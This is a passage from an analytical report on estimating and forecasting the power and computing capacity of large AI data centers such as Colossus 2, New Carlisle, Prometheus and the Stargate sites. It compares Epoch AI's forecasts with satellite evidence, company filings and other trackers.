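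Musk's figure was far too high. In the filing, which dates from May 2026 or later, SpaceX put the combined compute power of both Colossus sites at only "approximately 1.0 gigawatt". Even if the cooling model had underestimated Colossus 2 by a factor of two in January, the site would have had only 700 MW. The method could therefore expose a large exaggeration, but this case is much weaker evidence of its precision.

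The May forecast is harder to judge. In Epoch AI's timeline, the site passed 1 GW of facility power between April 6 and June 15, but the June figure assumes that SpaceX completed the expansion that its filing still described as planned. As a check, Epoch AI estimated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW.

Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, made a separate count from satellite images. In mid-May, it found about 59 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.3 GW, and no grid supply. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a site with 946 MW of IT power would need all of that capacity. The turbines make a site of more than 1 GW plausible, but they would have left almost no spare capacity.

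### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The same approach works in China, with more guesswork about the chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with three zones of nearly identical buildings. They excluded the northern zone because its buildings had far fewer cooling towers than the others, too few for powerful AI chips. They used the cooling model to estimate 286 MW of IT power for the four apparently complete buildings in the other zones.

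The images also contained signs that buildings were working. One showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, some fans had colored "ghosts". A satellite can record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving fan blade appears in several places. By August 2026, three of the four buildings had shown such signs. For the last one, Epoch AI used a local government notice that the building had passed a completion step in September, and added three months for installing the servers.

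In its database, Epoch AI lists the same four buildings at only 216 MW because it multiplies their capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district. Its general formulas don't include this step, so the Horinger figure isn't directly comparable with those for American sites.

Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales over time, assuming a four-month delay before the chips went into use. This gave about 113,000 chips for the three working buildings, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. By this estimate, Horinger had about 7% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI then listed for Colossus 2. Even at the top of the range, it would have only 13%.

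Counts of individual buildings are valuable in China because broader estimates disagree so much. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published figures for the country's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data center estimates. They counted more than 1,000 facilities with a total capacity of over 24 GW, including sites that don't specialize in AI.

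### A different ranking from SemiAnalysis

SemiAnalysis also uses permits and satellite images, along with property records and public records requests, but it ranks the largest AI sites differently from Epoch AI. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) compared the two early in the year. Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis' top two were groups of Google campuses around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio.

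Much of the disagreement between the two rankings probably comes from what each organization counts as one site, which can change the order even when both measure the same buildings correctly. SemiAnalysis combines campuses across a region if fast networks let them train a model together, whereas Epoch AI usually combines only buildings within about 10 km. SemiAnalysis put Google's Columbus group at more than 1 GW, but estimated that only about 500 MW was for AI. Epoch AI also had detailed entries for just 17 sites at the time, which may have contributed to the disagreement.

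## How the site forecasts compare with announcements and with what was built

When Epoch AI opened the hub on November 4, 2025, it named five sites that would likely pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026 and gave a month for each. According to its later estimates, three passed 1 GW two to four months later than forecast. The other two were still below 1 GW at the end of November 2026.

The table converts the hub's IT power to facility power with Epoch AI's default ratios, except at Abilene, where it uses 147 MW per building. Dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

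| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power in later estimates | Facility power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | 910 MW on March 23 | 910 × 1.2 = 1,092 MW | About two months late |
| Colossus 2 | February | 946 MW on June 15 | 946 × 1.4 = 1,324 MW | Up to four months late |
| Fairwater Atlanta (then listed as Microsoft Fayetteville) | March, borderline | 636 MW since June 14 | 636 × 1.2 = 763 MW | Not reached, no growth projected |
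| Prometheus | May | 676 MW on November 30 | 676 × 1.2 = 811 MW | Not reached, projected for 2027 |
| Abilene | July | 824 MW on November 1 | 8 × 147 = 1,176 MW | Three to four months late |

A different conversion would shift some of these dates. Amazon cools New Carlisle with outside air, so the overhead there may be low. At a ratio of 1.09, Google's average PUE, the site would have had 992 MW in March and passed 1 GW in October. The highest of Epoch AI's six values for facility power would put Abilene over 1 GW in September, with six buildings. Capacity also rises in steps, so Colossus 2 may have passed 1 GW well before June 15.

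None of the five sites was early, which suggests that the forecasts were too optimistic as a group. The forecasts looked at most nine months ahead. Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to need less than three more months, but it took four and a half. The projects were still fast. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to 1 GW in less than 16 months, although xAI had projected 12. New Carlisle took about 25 months and Abilene 29.

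### How firm the dates are

Many of the "operational" dates are themselves Epoch AI estimates, so the table partly compares Epoch AI's forecasts with its own estimates. In February 2026, several generators at New Carlisle's buildings 12 to 16 still looked incomplete. Epoch AI estimated that these buildings opened on March 23, based on how long earlier buildings had taken. Amazon has confirmed an earlier stage. The head of its cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, which fits the first seven buildings. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* also supports the March date, since its own satellite analysis has the site passing 1 GW that month.

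The evidence at the other two sites is mixed. Oracle confirmed six of Abilene's buildings but not the last two, which took the site past 1 GW. The June figure for Colossus 2 assumes that SpaceX had finished a planned expansion, and the visible equipment is consistent with that assumption.

Fairwater Atlanta fell short of its forecast more in size than in timing. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, all four of Microsoft's known buildings have been operating since June, and two more buildings, whose tenant is unknown, are under construction. The difference between 763 MW and 1 GW is within the usual error of Epoch AI's power estimates, and Epoch AI had called this forecast borderline.

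### Finished tents without power at Prometheus

Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, missed its forecast by the most. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes the site as a mix of ordinary buildings, rented buildings and weatherproof tents. The 18 tents account for about 460 MW of the 1,022 MW of IT power planned there and depend on new gas plants nearby.

By May 2026, most of the tents had roofs, but none was operating. Infrared drone video from August 31 showed heat coming from the roof vents of four of the six southern tents. Turbines with 69% of the southern plant's capacity were running, which is consistent with four of the six tents operating. The 12 northern tents looked complete but had no power plant to run them. Epoch AI therefore estimated the site's power at 471 MW.

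Epoch AI now believes that the site had 368 MW of IT power from January until late August, or about 440 MW of facility power. That is well below an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about 691 MW, reported by TechSpot, which was presumably for facility power because the hub tracked that at first. Epoch AI has also reduced its computing estimate for late February, from the 490,000 H100e it listed in June 2026 to 419,000.

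The site's entry doesn't explain the reduction. The most likely reason is that Epoch AI had counted tents that had roofs and equipment but no electricity yet, though a change in the assumed chips or overhead may have contributed.

The 676 MW in the table could be too high for the same reason. By October 2, Epoch AI had entered November 30 as the date when the southern and northern plants would be fully running. It based this on documents that gave dates such as "late 2026" and on September drone images that showed all the northern turbines installed but none operating. The hub's increase to 676 MW at the end of November seems to come from that projection, so the August figure of 471 MW is the last one supported by direct evidence.

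If the remaining buildings open as planned, Prometheus will pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2027, assuming facility power is 1.2 times IT power, or in January 2027, assuming it is 1.4 times. Six of the tents can't open until another gas plant is ready, which is due in 2028.

### The computing forecast for Colossus 2

Epoch AI also forecast that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e. On November 27, Epoch AI listed it at 1.112 million, about a fifth below the forecast. On November 30, Epoch AI listed it first, at 1.475 million, so the forecast now looks accurate.

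The new figure needs more confirmation than the old one. It is listed with 1,246 MW of IT power, which would mean about 1.7 GW for the whole facility at a facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.4, but Cleanview counted only 1.3 GW of turbines in May. SpaceX may have added more since then, or the site may have less overhead than Epoch AI assumes.

A larger grid connection could eventually close the gap. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that Musk announced one on November 29, saying it would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power", but gave no date for it. The only approval Voltgrid News found from the regional power supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority, was for more than 100 MW, and SpaceX's AI unit has to build the lines and transformers itself.

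### Fairwater Wisconsin and Hyperion

Epoch AI's forecasts for two larger sites have moved further. In November 2025 it expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to be ready in March 2026 and the whole campus by September 2027. The first building opened on April 16, 2026, according to a Microsoft post. Epoch AI now expects the second building in February 2027 and the other nine in May 2028.

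Along with the schedule, the plan changed from four very large buildings to 11, and the projected capacity fell from 3.3 GW to about 2.7 GW. Satellite images from May 2026 showed land regraded for the last nine buildings. The forecast date for those nine assumes they will take two years from that point, an average construction time.

W.Media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026) reported in June that Microsoft had declared its Wisconsin site "fully operational", but Epoch AI counted one of 11 planned buildings as running, with 369 MW of IT power. Both can be true if Microsoft meant only the project it announced in 2024.

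Electricity is again the constraint at Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* reports that three of the nine main buildings were complete in September 2026 and that their cooling was nearly complete. But Epoch AI projects no computing there until the end of 2028, when the utility Entergy expects to have two gas plants running. It had previously forecast a first phase in January 2028. Some buildings could open sooner if Meta can get enough grid power before the plants are ready.

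Epoch AI has also changed its projection for Hyperion. On November 6, 2026, it listed 1,632 MW of IT power, with completion in 2028. Three weeks later, it projected 2,064 MW at the end of 2029.

The computing forecasts for both sites have hardly changed. Epoch AI originally forecast about 5 million H100e for each, and now forecasts 4.5 million for Fairwater Wisconsin and 5.2 million for Hyperion. Both figures depend heavily on future chips, which Epoch AI assumes will do about twice as much computing per watt as those in Fairwater's first building.

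### Stargate's seven American sites

In April 2026, Epoch AI found activity at all seven US sites of the $500 billion Stargate program and projected that they would exceed 9 GW of facility power by 2029.

| Site | Planned facility power | State in April 2026 | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Two of eight buildings operating | November 2026 (estimated complete) |
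| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Steel frames for three buildings | November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundations | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Frame and roof of first building | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundations | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundations | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Cleared land | No date |

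Abilene was the only site with working capacity in April, and Epoch AI at first overstated it. On April 17, Epoch AI reported that four buildings were operating with a total capacity of 0.6 GW. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete from above in March, although there were fewer cars outside them than outside the first two. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational. The next day, Epoch AI cut its figure to 0.3 GW and moved its forecast for the whole site's completion from the third quarter to the fourth.

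Oracle's April figure is consistent with the 618 MW it reported for six buildings in September if both refer to IT power. At 103 MW of IT power each, two buildings have 206 MW and six have 618 MW. Two buildings have about 0.3 GW of facility power, so 618 MW of facility power would cover only about four. Epoch AI assumes that "delivered" means the chips were installed and ready to use.

The corrected timeline may still be slightly early. Epoch AI lists buildings 3 and 4 as opening on May 23, but Cleanview reports that they were not yet online in June, citing a press release from the developer Crusoe.

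Abilene will also be smaller than OpenAI once intended, because OpenAI dropped a plan to expand it to 2.1 GW and decided to put the added capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site, so OpenAI's decision may not reduce the total capacity built there.

At Shackelford County, the developer Vantage had promised to hand over the first building in late 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* takes the February 2027 construction end date from a state filing and adds six months for installing and testing equipment, so it projects that the first building will start operating in August 2027. The projection for the complete site remains late 2028.

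The New Mexico site has a more serious problem, because the state's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline for it in March 2026, according to Cleanview. ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), from the Russian trade press, reports that SemiAnalysis expects gas supply problems to delay the site by a year or two. In September, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected completion in the fourth quarter of 2028. A construction schedule can easily fail to reflect this kind of delay, because the buildings may progress normally even if the gas supply is late.

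*Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) reported a groundbreaking ceremony in June at the Saline Township site in Michigan, but Epoch AI had already seen foundation work there in a March image.

### Delays of months or years

The evidence that gigawatt sites are arriving close to schedule is strongest for sites where construction was well advanced in late 2025. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene all passed 1 GW within about four months of their forecast dates. Fairwater Wisconsin's first building was only weeks late.

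Industry-wide data are consistent with this. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on 138 projects and weekly satellite monitoring, found that projects that break ground were being built five months faster than before. SemiAnalysis dismissed reports that half of the data centers due in 2026 were late. Over six months, its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for rented ones. Individual sites can be delayed without changing the total much, but the total would probably have changed more if half of all projects were badly late.

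Cleanview argues the opposite, mainly about OpenAI. Crusoe built Abilene's first two buildings in 12 months, faster than any others Cleanview has measured. Crusoe started the next two in March 2025 and planned to finish them in a year, but they took longer. Cleanview estimates that when New Carlisle passed 1 GW, it had five times Abilene's capacity. Cleanview also cites reporting by The Information that equipment problems took Abilene offline for days at a time during its first winter.

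Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, while Cleanview gives $9–11 billion for a typical building without chips. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the operator of a grid-connected site pays for power plants later, through its electricity bills. Crusoe's figure may also be per gigawatt of IT power, in which case it would be about $13.4 billion per gigawatt of facility power at Abilene's ratio of facility power to IT power.

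Cleanview concludes that grid power delivered the first gigawatt site and that OpenAI's reliance on its own power plants is a gamble. Colossus 2, which ran on gas turbines, is a counterexample because it went from land clearing to 1 GW about ten months faster than New Carlisle. But Prometheus, where the tents are finished, and Hyperion, where the buildings are nearly finished, show how a late power plant can hold up a whole site.

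Other evidence of delays concerns deadlines that companies set themselves. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that in December 2025 Oracle postponed several OpenAI sites from 2027 to 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a Financial Times analysis, based on SynMax's data, which found that major projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others would miss their 2026 deadlines by more than three months. The companies denied this. Such delays are compatible with SynMax's finding that construction has become faster, because a project can be built faster than the historical average and still miss an ambitious deadline.

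### Announcements that never become sites

Epoch AI's hub lists only sites where construction has begun, so it can't show how many announced data centers fail to start. SynMax's five-month improvement also covers only sites where construction has begun. Both therefore give a more favorable picture than a list of everything companies had announced would.

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will cancel or scale back 51% of the giant projects proposed from 2021 to 2024. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February, citing the data firm Sightline Climate, that up to 11 GW of capacity due in 2026 showed no signs of construction. Since a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, most of that capacity was unlikely to open that year.

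Projects that have raised money can also fall behind schedule. Fermi America raised $746 million in October 2025 to build what it said would be the world's largest data center. Six months later, *The World's Largest Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (Thomas, 2026) used satellite images to show that the project was at least a year behind the schedule the company had given investors.

The announcements keep getting larger. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, August 2026) reports a single lease for more capacity than Epoch AI projects for all seven Stargate sites together.
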